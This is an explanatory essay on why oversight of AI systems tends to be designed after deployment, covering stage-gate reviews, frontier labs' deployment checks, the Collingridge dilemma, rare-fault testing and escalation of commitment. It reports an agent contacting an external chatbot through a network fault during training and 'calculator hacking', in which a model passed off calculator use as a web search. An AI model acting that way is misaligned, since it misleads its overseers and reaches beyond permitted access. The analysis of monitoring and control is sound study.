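# Why oversight of AI is designed after deployment, and whether anything forces it earlier

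## Where the checks fall between first idea and release

Oversight of a computer system means the arrangements that let people watch, correct and stop it. Accountability, which is related but separate, is someone's duty to explain the system's effects and bear the consequences. Both require someone to decide what the system will record, who will read the records, who may switch the system off, and where people harmed by it can complain. Technology projects usually leave those decisions until the system is in use, and AI projects have mostly done the same.

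Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Accountable Algorithms* that legislators and courts still relied on tools that earlier generations had developed to oversee human decision-makers, and that these tools often failed when applied to computers.

### From idea to launch

Companies commonly develop products through a stage-gate process, in which stages of work are separated by decisions to continue, pause, redo the work or stop. *The Stage-Gate Model*, by the management researcher Robert Cooper, describes a discovery period, when a company gathers ideas, followed by five stages. In the first, the concept stage, a team quickly assesses the market and the technology. In the second, it builds a business case, with proper market research, feasibility studies and a financial evaluation. In the third, development, it produces a working prototype. In the fourth, testing and validation, users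 try the product in pilots and field trials, and the team also tests the production process. Full production and sale begin in the fifth stage, launch. The team then monitors the product and fixes problems until a formal post-launch review, after which routine management takes over.

A project must pass a gate before each of the five stages. The team brings agreed deliverables, such as test results or a financial analysis. The gatekeepers, senior managers who control the money and staff, judge whether the project is ready for the next stage and how valuable it is to the business. They then choose one of four outcomes. "Go" commits budget and people to the next stage and sets the date of the next gate. "Kill" ends the project. "Hold" suspends it, and "Recycle" sends the team back to redo work.

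Cooper, who coined the term "Stage-Gate" and holds the trademark in Canada and Europe, cites a benchmarking study in which 88% of US firms developing products used the process, and a more recent worldwide survey that put the share using it or something similar at about 54%. Both figures measure adoption and don't show how often a gate ends a project.

The last decision before release is the launch gate. Many organisations hold a readiness review shortly before it, to check formally that the system is fit to go live. Reviewers report their findings to the gatekeepers who decide whether to release the system, although the same people may do both on the same day. In some industries a public authority makes the final decision. Where the law requires pre-market approval, nobody may sell a product until that authority has agreed. This can involve the authority well before the final decision. Kwon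 and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that pharmaceutical companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing.

Managers could make oversight a deliverable as early as the business case. But a project can pass the two tests Cooper lists, readiness and commercial attractiveness, and still give customers no way to contest what the product does to them. Unless a gate requires one, the team may not consider the issue until after launch, when it is already dealing with complaints.

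### From training to release

An ordinary AI project fits this sequence fairly well. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) divides a project into a value proposition (whether there is a problem that AI would solve better than the present arrangement), data collection, statistical modelling, testing and validation, and deployment. The usual check happens during testing and validation, when the team decides whether the model performs well enough. That decision depends on earlier choices about which measures to use and which groups to test the model on.

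Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, go through a longer and less orderly process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes six stages. Developers collect and clean data. They pre-train a base model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they alternate between further training and tests until the model meets their specifications. They then combine it with an interface, filters and other software, deploy the system, and continue to monitor and update it. These stages often overlap, and the developer will probably keep changing the model after release, so a launch gate does not separate building from use as cleanly as it does for a car, for example.

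Deployment means putting a system to real use. It is internal when only the developer's own staff use the system and external when others do. Release is external deployment, whether to a few selected partners or to everyone. Some sources use these terms differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "model release" only for giving others access to the base model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) counts a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks inside a laboratory, even if customers can use it too, because the staff-only definition leaves out models that do safety-critical work in-house while also being on sale. That objection is fair if the aim is to list everything a company should disclose, but the staff-only definition works better for following a model through time because it marks off the period before release.

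Kwon and Casper stress that an AI system deployed internally is already doing valuable work, often with fewer safeguards than the public version will have. Staff may use "helpful-only" models, which developers build to comply with any request. An internal system may also have permission to change code or start training runs, which no outside customer would get. Outsiders see little of this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found it unclear whether companies assess internal systems as they do released ones, and described its own account as partly speculative for that reason.

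OpenAI has published enough to show where one company now puts its checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which appeared in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises the arrangements:

- During research the company trains and tests the model in an environment cut off from the internet and monitors what it does.
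- Before staff may use the model in their daily work, it has to pass tests of alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and of how easily people can monitor it. At that point it gains access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.
- Before release come further safety evaluations, automated attempts to break the safeguards and, for the most capable models, tests by outside parties. OpenAI also goes back over the alerts that monitoring raised during internal use.

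OpenAI's main frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets out how the decision is made. A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group uses two documents, one on whether the model has crossed a dangerous threshold and one on the design and effectiveness of the safeguards. In product development terms, those documents are the deliverables and the leadership is the gatekeeper.

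OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies checks earlier to more capable models. A model that reaches the "High" capability threshold cannot be deployed until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The companion *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to recording why it accepts a model's remaining risks and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. It applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal ones only in some cases.

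Another check near release is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases and that methods for frontier AI are still immature. Developers can write one earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training that rewards a model for good results, but it called full safety cases an aspiration.

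*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) places silent shadow trials, clinical pilots and staged rollouts in the last part of product development. In a staged rollout, a team releases the system to successively larger groups and can halt between them. A medical team may begin more cautiously with a shadow trial, in which the system runs alongside normal care and nobody acts on its output.

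### Design, exercise and accountability

People who complain that oversight came too late may mean any of three things, and the remedy differs for each.

When people say that oversight of AI comes after deployment, they may mean its design, which includes the logs, the monitors, the means of stopping the system, and the route for an appeal. All of these can be in place before the system has any users.

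People who say oversight comes after deployment may mean that this is when people exercise it, by reading alerts, halting the system or reversing a decision. Much of this can't happen until the system is running. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) contrasts auditing after deployment with evaluation beforehand, which typically relies on benchmarks or on data held back from training. Tests before launch can't fully cover what happens once a system is in use, when its inputs can drift away from its training data and its biases can grow as people and the system react to each other.

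A check can still fail if people act on it too late, as a training incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows. 日本時事新聞 reports that an agent working on a training task sent a question to an external chatbot through a fault in the network settings. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, yet the job ran on for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI now has a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but that limit doesn't cover the time people take to give the order.

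Or they may mean accountability. Kroll, in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, treats it as a relationship, and insists that those who create, operate and control a system can and must answer for its results. Nobody can answer for a harm before it happens, so some delay here is natural. What an organisation can settle in advance is who will have to answer, and with what evidence. Good oversight does not settle that by itself. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, say of their own requirements for oversight that meeting them would not necessarily assure accountability. (They use the word more narrowly than here, for governance and after-the-fact review, and call direct limits and interventions "control". They also make the useful point that oversight meant to prevent harm always depends on control: an alert is worth little to someone who has no means of acting on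 it.)

Of the three, late design does the most lasting damage, because it limits what anyone can do afterwards. A small invented case shows how.

A city wants software to screen applications for housing benefit. The system will approve the clear cases, refuse the clear failures and pass the rest to caseworkers. During design, the team decides to store one line per application: name, date, outcome. Storing more would mean a bigger database and an argument with the privacy officer. At the launch review, the system agrees with experienced caseworkers on 94% of the test cases, which is above target, and the managers approve the launch.

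In its first year the system handles 40,000 applications and refuses 6,000. Then a refused applicant appeals and asks why. The office's only record of the decision is a date and the word "refused". The supplier has retrained the model four times since, and the income figures came from a tax feed that overwrites its data every month. Nobody kept the inputs or the version of the model that produced the decision, so nobody can rerun it, and the official handling the appeal can't explain it even if they want to.

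The office can start keeping a full log now, which will help next year's applicants, but it can only decide the 6,000 refused cases again. At two hours each, that would take 12,000 hours, about a year's work for seven caseworkers. The new decisions would show what caseworkers think today without explaining why the system refused the applications. Adding a record of the inputs, model version and score at the design stage would have taken a few days of programming and the argument with the privacy officer.

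Publishing the source code would not solve the office's problem either. Kroll and colleagues explain that with machine learning, the code shows the learning method but not the rule that the model learned from its data. They propose using technical tools at the design stage so that reviewers will have the evidence they need later. For instance, an agency could commit to its rules before using them, in a form that outsiders can verify afterwards. They argue that the tools available during a system's design and construction are far more powerful than anything added later.

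Frontier developers face the same problem and have more records to lose. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the records an auditor would want from each phase, including the change history of the training code, raw logs of adversarial testing, access logs from the live system, and snapshots of the model at set points in training, which a company can't go back and take later.

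A log of the inputs and score lets someone repeat a decision, but it may not give a reason the applicant would recognise, since some models learn rules that no human can explain. Kroll and colleagues reply that choosing such a model is itself a design decision. Keeping a perfect log also does not oblige anyone to read it.

### Why the delay, and what might shorten it

Four explanations have been offered for the delay, and all of them could be true of the same project. The first is that nobody can know a technology's harms until people use it. The second is that by the final check, the organisation has already put so much into the project that it continues even if the project is failing, a pattern researchers call escalation of commitment. The third is that people in readiness reviews come to accept a known departure from the standard because nothing bad has followed yet, which is called the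 normalisation of deviance. The fourth is that the people who want a delay tend to lack power before release. The remedies raise five disputed questions: whether AI companies' own launch gates ever stop a launch, whether staged rollouts catch harm while it is small, whether safety cases written before release change decisions, whether laws and governments bring oversight forward, and whether checking at release is already too late. Because a remedy may change only what a developer wrote down, the evidence that matters in each dispute is a change in what the developer built or when it launched.

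## The case that harms cannot be known before use

The classic argument that oversight has to come late is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, Collingridge writes, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, or the dilemma of control.

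Croy (1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have predicted air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. The harms are obvious now but hard to undo because the car has become entrenched. So many other things depend on it that changing the car means changing them too.

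As Croy breaks down the argument, people can avoid a harm only if they know it will happen and can still change the technology. Early predictions are unreliable, and by the time there is evidence, the technology has become too rigid to change. Collingridge thought better forecasting would not help, because with a truly new technology people cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them.

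If he was right, a team that leaves oversight until after launch may not yet know what to watch for, so the delay is not necessarily careless.

### How a rare fault escapes testing

For AI systems, part of the problem can be quantified. Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, and a developer runs *n* independent test conversations that resemble real use. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

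If a fault appears with probability *p* in each independent test, the probability that *n* tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest fault rate consistent with *n* clean tests at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Any fault more common than that would probably have shown up in the tests.

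Drug researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, describes using it when a particular side effect never appears in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no harmful events does not show that a treatment causes none, and that a reader should also ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked. This warning applies equally to software.

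The table applies the formula to a fault that occurs once in a million conversations.

| Clean tests | Fault rates ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance that the tests would have caught the one-in-a-million fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | above 3 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | above 3 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | above 3 in 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | above 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% |

A developer who runs 10,000 tests therefore has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day with the system, the fault will occur about 100 times a day. At that rate, users would have the 3 million conversations in the last row in about 43 minutes.

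These numbers are realistic. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. They also drop the assumption that every query is equally risky. If query *i* has probability *p*ᵢ of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). A few unusual queries often account for much of the risk, and a small test set may contain none of them.

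This assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the testers recognise a fault when they see it. If either assumption is false, finding no faults is weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

### Learning from use

AI companies use this limit on testing as an argument for release. Under a policy they call iterative deployment, they release a series of increasingly capable systems and apply what they learn from each one to the next. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", since it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. It therefore released systems gradually, to a widening group of people, and adjusted the safeguards as it learned.

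OpenAI also said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI generally smarter than humans) that deploying weaker systems first would reduce the number of situations in which society has only "one shot to get it right". People and governments would have time to understand the technology and write rules for it while the stakes were fairly low, which they could not do if nothing were released until a very powerful system was ready.

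OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases the policy on the assumption that AI will progress steadily. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which made it sensible to treat early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. It initially withheld its language model GPT-2 for that reason. After changing its view, it wrote that in a world of steady progress "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". But if one model is far more capable than the last, experience with the last may not reveal the new model's dangers. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models useful but not definitive.

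There is good evidence that use reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods. During monitored internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, retrained the model and added safeguards before restoring limited access. It concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

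This was a real change to a system, prompted by use without any public release. So even if a company can learn only from use, it doesn't necessarily need the public's use. But staff differ from the public and are far fewer, so internal deployment will reveal a model's habits on long technical tasks much better than it will reveal what a lonely teenager might do with it. How well gradual release to outsiders catches such problems is a separate question that depends on the cases.

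### The cost of waiting

The other argument for releasing early is that delay withholds benefits. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted enormous gains in quality of life from faster scientific progress and higher productivity. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Greg Brockman, the company's president, pointed to scientific discovery, treatments for disease and defence against cyberattacks, and called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

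The argument is strongest when combined with the arithmetic. Suppose a developer spends another month doubling its clean tests from 10,000 to 20,000. It can now rule out fault rates above 1.5 in 10,000, but its chance of having seen the one-in-a-million fault has risen only from 1% to 2%. Meanwhile, everyone the system would have helped that month has gone without. Some can wait, but a patient who needed a treatment may not be able to. On these assumptions, the extra month adds little safety and is certain to deprive people of help.

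But scale multiplies harms as well as benefits. Altman notes in the same essay that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, can do a great deal of damage. Whether a particular delay is worthwhile depends on how much good the system would do in the meantime, how bad the possible faults are, and what the developer would do with the time, so a general appeal to benefits can't settle it. A month spent repeating the same tests is worth much less than a month spent building a way to withdraw the model. The companies making the argument also earn money from release, which is a reason to ask them for estimates.

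After OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Helen Toner, a former member of its board, argued that pacing AI development means laboratories giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The length of the delay then depends on how much work remains to meet those standards.

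Developers who believe in AI's benefits still seem to consider some delays worthwhile. OpenAI says it spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety after training it and before releasing it to the public. In late November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that his company would postpone the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks. He said this was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports. On the same day Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

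The argument also applies only to work that delays a release. In the invented housing-benefit case, adding a proper log during development would not have noticeably delayed a decision for any applicant.

### Which harms are really unknowable

Developers can forecast some rare faults before seeing them. Jones and colleagues measure the probability that a model will answer each test query harmfully, even if the answer it actually gives is harmless. They then take the ten riskiest queries and, after a logarithmic transformation, fit a straight line relating a query's risk to how rarely queries that risky turn up. They extend the line to estimate how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set.

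In one study, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble, but hardly enough to certify that a model is safe. Another language model generated the queries about dangerous substances, and the method relies on the test queries resembling those the system will receive later.

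OpenAI has tried a testing method that is closer to real use, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It takes recent conversations with a released model, removes the final reply from each and has the unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders then check the new replies for misbehaviour. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, this method would have caught the one new kind of misalignment that OpenAI identified in the period. This was "calculator hacking", in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a web search.

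*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares simulated deployment with tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Among categories of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the older tests did so in 7. But in its worst error, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

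The simulation does not solve the problem of very rare faults either. OpenAI says the simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. By the formula above, a million simulated conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a fault that occurs once in ten million.

These results weaken Collingridge's claim about prediction without refuting it. The simulation works because it draws on records of an earlier model's use. Croy had already made the general point using the example of electric cars. In 1990, nobody could foresee all their effects, but people could forecast much more about them than people in 1908 could about cars. Most new AI models also have predecessors. The dilemma is most severe for the first system of its kind, or for one that people start using in a new way.

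Social harms are harder to forecast because they depend on how people respond. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma in practice, says the most difficult cases include risks that depend on behavioural, social or political responses, and technologies with broad, poorly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI fits both descriptions. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) gives the example of emotional dependency on a chatbot, which builds up over months, and argues that no fixed test of a model's outputs before release could detect it.

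Yet the same paper contains considerable evidence that developers could have known about some harms before release. In 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Williams and Scurrell trace this and many other incidents to a single mistake, testing systems as if every user were a typical adult. That diagnosis seems stretched for some of their cases, such as a finance employee deceived by a deepfake video call, but it fits the voice assistant well, because its developer could have foreseen that children would use it at home.

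They also cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. This counts against the view that oversight comes late because the harms cannot be known earlier. A team that cannot predict the harms has the most reason to plan how to look for them, and it can write that plan without knowing what it will find. Similarly, the housing office could not have known which applicants the software would wrongly refuse, but it could be sure that some refused applicants would appeal.

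Ignorance also cannot explain a launch that goes ahead with a fault the reviewers have already found and accepted. The normalisation of deviance can explain such a launch.

### Keeping decisions reversible

Collingridge argued for making decisions that are easy to correct, rather than waiting for harms to appear. As Croy quotes him, that means a mistake can be "discovered quickly and cheaply" and imposes only small costs, which people can remove quickly and at little expense. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite his dilemma without engaging much with the rest of his work, which is largely about alternatives to waiting.

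Genus and Stirling set out several ways to limit the damage from a mistaken choice of technology. Decision-makers can keep alternatives available so that they don't depend on one technology. They can favour systems with a low "control cost", Collingridge's term for the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. If they cannot estimate that cost, they should choose options with low fixed costs, so that they lose less if they abandon one. They can also prefer many small units to a few large ones, and systems whose performance suffers little while a mistake goes uncorrected.

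Almost all the preparation for finding and correcting an AI system's mistakes has to happen early, because by the time a harm appears, earlier design choices have largely fixed how hard it is to correct. Finding a mistake quickly requires logs, monitors and people with time to read them. Correcting it easily requires an earlier version to return to and customers who can manage without the new one for a while. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights people have already downloaded.

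Collingridge also held that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. This may be his most useful point for oversight, because an engineer can check whether a model has a working off switch, or how long it takes to restore the previous version, without predicting any harms. The less a team can foresee, the more it needs these safeguards at launch. The dilemma is therefore a reason to design oversight early, even though people often use it to justify waiting.

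Croy raises a serious objection. Reversibility costs money, and people are least able to judge how much of it to buy in the early days. Nobody in 1908 could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew it would need monitoring. Without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, people cannot tell whether preparing for them is worth the money. Croy adds that it can be reasonable to accept less flexibility when a goal is urgent, such as finding a cure for AIDS. He would settle for ensuring that at least some of the alternatives under development are easy to correct.

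This is a good argument against sacrificing whatever it takes to stay flexible. It has less force against a log, a rollback procedure or a limit on early access, since engineers can estimate what those require and they help with many different faults. It also shows why a team will sometimes prepare for the wrong thing. OpenAI could suspend its long-running model in 2026 because it had restricted access and was watching what happened. It had no monitor that followed the model's whole course of action until after the failures, but its earlier precautions gave it time to build one.

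Large projects are harder to correct in this way. Collingridge studied nuclear power and the US space shuttle, among other cases, and identified the features that made such technologies hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He also thought competition narrows the options people are willing to consider. Frontier AI has all of these features. Developers spend much of the money before a model has any outside users, so a project can become expensive to change while its harms are still unknown.

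## The case that a late gate comes after the real decision

By the time a product reaches its launch gate, the company has usually spent most of the development budget and told customers when to expect it. If a reviewer then finds that nobody has built a way to monitor or stop the system, the reviewer can delay a nearly finished product or let it go ahead. If reviewers in this position almost always let it go ahead, the company really decided against oversight months earlier, when it approved a design without any.

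There are two reasons to expect a late gate to come after the real decision. Managers tend to stick with projects they already believe in, even after bad news. Oversight also costs more to add at the end, so even an unbiased reviewer may conclude that it isn't worth the money.

### Small bets first

Cooper built the stage-gate process around small early commitments. He compares it to five-card stud poker, in which players place bigger bets as they see more cards. Each stage should give managers better information before they pay for the next, more expensive one. No single decision commits the company to the whole project, and managers can cancel a weak project before spending much on it.

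This depends on managers being willing to cancel projects. *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012) surveyed 211 businesses with median sales of $1 billion. In about half, managers used gate meetings to share information or hear updates, and the meetings did not produce decisions. Missed and cancelled meetings were also common in about half. Only 37.3% of the businesses said their gatekeepers generally made high-quality contributions. Of the businesses with the best commercial results, 85% had written criteria for continuing or ending a project, compared with about a quarter of those with the worst.

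Cooper (2008), in *Perspective*, called for "gates with teeth", meaning gates at which managers actually end weak projects. The survey may even make gates look better than they are, because its respondents volunteered from the contact lists of two organisations that study management practice, one of them run by Cooper and Edgett. Companies with no interest in the subject would be unlikely to appear on those lists.

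Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied how projects at Sony Ericsson, a former maker of mobile phones, gathered momentum despite the gates. Early on, people could rarely show that a business case was wrong because so much was uncertain. Better information came later, but by then staff were focused on finishing the project, which discouraged them from updating the case. When someone did revise a case downwards, the project attracted more attention inside the company, which seemed to make managers less likely to cancel it. Data from a second company showed the same pattern.

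A team could easily set aside a worry about oversight in the same way. Early on, nobody can prove that a missing safeguard will hurt anyone, and later the team is busy finishing the product.

### What managers do with bad news

Barry Staw, who studies behaviour in organisations, ran the classic experiment on escalation of commitment in 1976. Participants played a finance executive whose company could give an extra $10 million to only one of two product divisions. They then read how both divisions had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between the two. Some had made the first choice, while others learned that someone else had made it. People gave far more to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.

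Later researchers have had trouble repeating Staw's result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave his scenario to 365 people, about 50% more than he had tested, and found no escalation. Participants put more money into whichever division looked more promising. Unlike Staw, the researchers did not ask people to justify their first choice, which might matter if escalation comes from defending a position. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to repeat the experiment, lists this failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. Staw's particular claim, that people escalate because they feel responsible for the original choice, is therefore weakly supported.

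Experiments on product launches give firmer evidence that managers continue for too long, whatever the cause. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked senior executives whether to continue a failing new product. Between 45% and 100% chose to continue, depending on the conditions. When the researchers gave the same financial information to 20 academic experts, all 20 chose to stop.

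*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) used a similar case to find out why. Participants, mostly MBA students and some middle managers, read about a company considering spending $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved truck valve. The first forecast was good, but after two years on the market, sales were poor because of a production fault that nobody could correct. An analyst's report showed that the company would do better to withdraw the valve and sell the equipment. Of the 130 people in the final analysis, 68 (52%) chose to continue.

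Some of these participants had made the launch decision themselves, with a promotion at stake. Others had only given their opinion of the valve's prospects before their boss decided, and had then supposedly spent two years on another project. Those who had made the decision were more likely to continue. But once the researchers controlled for each person's current beliefs about the valve's prospects, involvement in the launch had no statistically significant effect.

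Early optimism seemed to cause most of the escalation. People who had started with a high opinion of the valve rated its later market share and growth more favourably than the new figures justified. Participants also gave more weight to whichever factors had turned out better than they expected. In this experiment, a person who had approved nothing could still escalate because they had already formed a good opinion of the product.

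This was one laboratory study, and a statistically non-significant result does not prove that involvement is harmless. But if the finding holds more widely, a safety reviewer who has attended a year of enthusiastic briefings is not really independent, even if someone else approved the project.

Novel products may be especially hard to stop. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone had managers decide at each stage of an imaginary project whether to continue. Some managers were given an innovative product, and others a modest improvement on an existing one. Managers were more committed to the innovative product, even when its prospects were poor. In a further experiment, published in 2002, they found that managers who had started a project were less likely to see that it was failing, and more likely to keep funding it, than managers who had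 taken it over. That result fits Staw's account better than the valve study does, although people who start a project also usually think well of it.

Escalation also seems to be common in software. For *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000), Keil, Mann and Rai surveyed information systems auditors and estimated that 30% to 40% of such projects escalate to some degree. The figure is now old and rests on the auditors' judgements. The best explanation in the study was a "completion effect", which Biyalogorsky and colleagues describe as replacing the goal of the best financial return with the goal of finishing the project. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* combined 20 experiments on sunk costs, meaning money already spent that cannot be recovered. It found that sunk costs had a large effect on people's willingness to continue, and a larger one when the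 project involved IT.

Most people may still resist the sunk cost effect in simpler situations. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) let participants earn a lottery through work, then offered to exchange it for a clearly better one. Only 23% kept the worse lottery, and the researchers attributed about a third of that effect to people's general reluctance to give up something they own.

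### Rules and reviewers that helped

Boulding and colleagues tested five ways to make executives more willing to withdraw a product. Better information did not help much, and neither did asking executives at launch to set their own rule for when they would withdraw it. Some ignored their rule when the time came. Committing executives in advance to a predetermined rule and bringing in a new person to decide worked best. The new person did slightly better, but neither remedy completely removed the bias toward continuing. Even in the control condition, 14 of 41 executives continued.

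Evidence from real projects provides some support for changing the decision-maker. *Escalation of commitment in NPD and cost saving IT projects* (van der Pas and van der Pas, 2019) examined 820 projects over four and a half years. Projects were more likely to pass a gate when the same manager had also decided the previous one. This is what the experiments would lead us to expect, but it doesn't prove that the extra approvals were mistakes, since a manager who knows a project well may have good reasons to approve it.

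In the same data, large projects that had passed the first gate were also more likely than small ones to pass later gates. The first approval of a large project may therefore matter more than any later review.

These results suggest that it matters who writes the rules for oversight. A team that promises to add monitoring "if problems appear" has set its own stopping rule, and that kind of rule did little to help the executives. An AI company that writes and can revise its own launch thresholds may have a similar weakness, although a company can bind its staff in ways that a private resolution cannot. A stronger arrangement would set the rule before anyone knows the test results and give the decision to someone who has not been following the project. Biyalogorsky and colleagues also suggest making decision-makers write down how they might be wrong, so that they have to pay attention to bad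 news.

### The price of late oversight

A launch gate could come too late even if nobody at it were biased. Consider an invented company whose product will do some harm if it is sold without oversight. For simplicity, assume that oversight would prevent all the harm. The company expects to bear €1.5 million of that harm itself, through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers. Monitoring and an off switch would cost €500,000 if engineers included them in the design. Adding them at the launch gate would cost €2.5 million, because engineers would have to reopen finished code, repeat the tests and postpone the launch.

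At the design stage, an unbiased reviewer orders the oversight because it costs 5 and saves 15. By the launch gate, the same oversight costs 25 and still saves 15, so the same reviewer waives it. The decision changes only because oversight has become more expensive. The reviewer has learned nothing new about the danger and has correctly ignored the money already spent.

Suppose customers and other people would bear a further 30 of harm, bringing the total to 45. Oversight would then be worth having overall, even at the late price of 25, but the reviewer counts only the company's share of 15. The table shows what the company would do if it had to bear all the harm.

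| When the company decides | It bears 15 of the harm | It bears all 45 |
|---|---|---|
| At design, when oversight costs 5 | Includes it and saves 10 | Includes it and saves 40 |
| At the launch gate, when oversight costs 25 | Waives it and saves 10 | Adds it and saves 20 |

More generally, let *e* be the cost of including oversight at the design stage, *l* the cost of adding it at the launch gate, and *h* the harm that the company expects to bear. A self-interested company will include oversight at the design stage if *h* is greater than *e*, but will add it at the launch gate only if *h* is greater than *l*. When *h* is between *e* and *l*, as 15 is between 5 and 25, the product will have oversight only if the company decides at the design stage.

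The outcome can change if the company decides earlier, if engineers reduce *l* by making the product easy to modify (as Collingridge recommended), or if a law raises *h* by making the company pay for harm to others. But if the company still waits until launch, it will spend 20 more than it needed to.

Cancelling the product is even less attractive to the reviewer. Suppose the product would bring in 60 after launch, before subtracting the cost of any harm or late oversight. Launching it as it stands is worth 45 to the company, adding oversight first is worth 35, and cancelling is worth nothing. The project team can do this calculation too. A project manager who expects the reviewer to give way, and whose bonus depends on the budget, has a reason to leave oversight out of the design and save 5.

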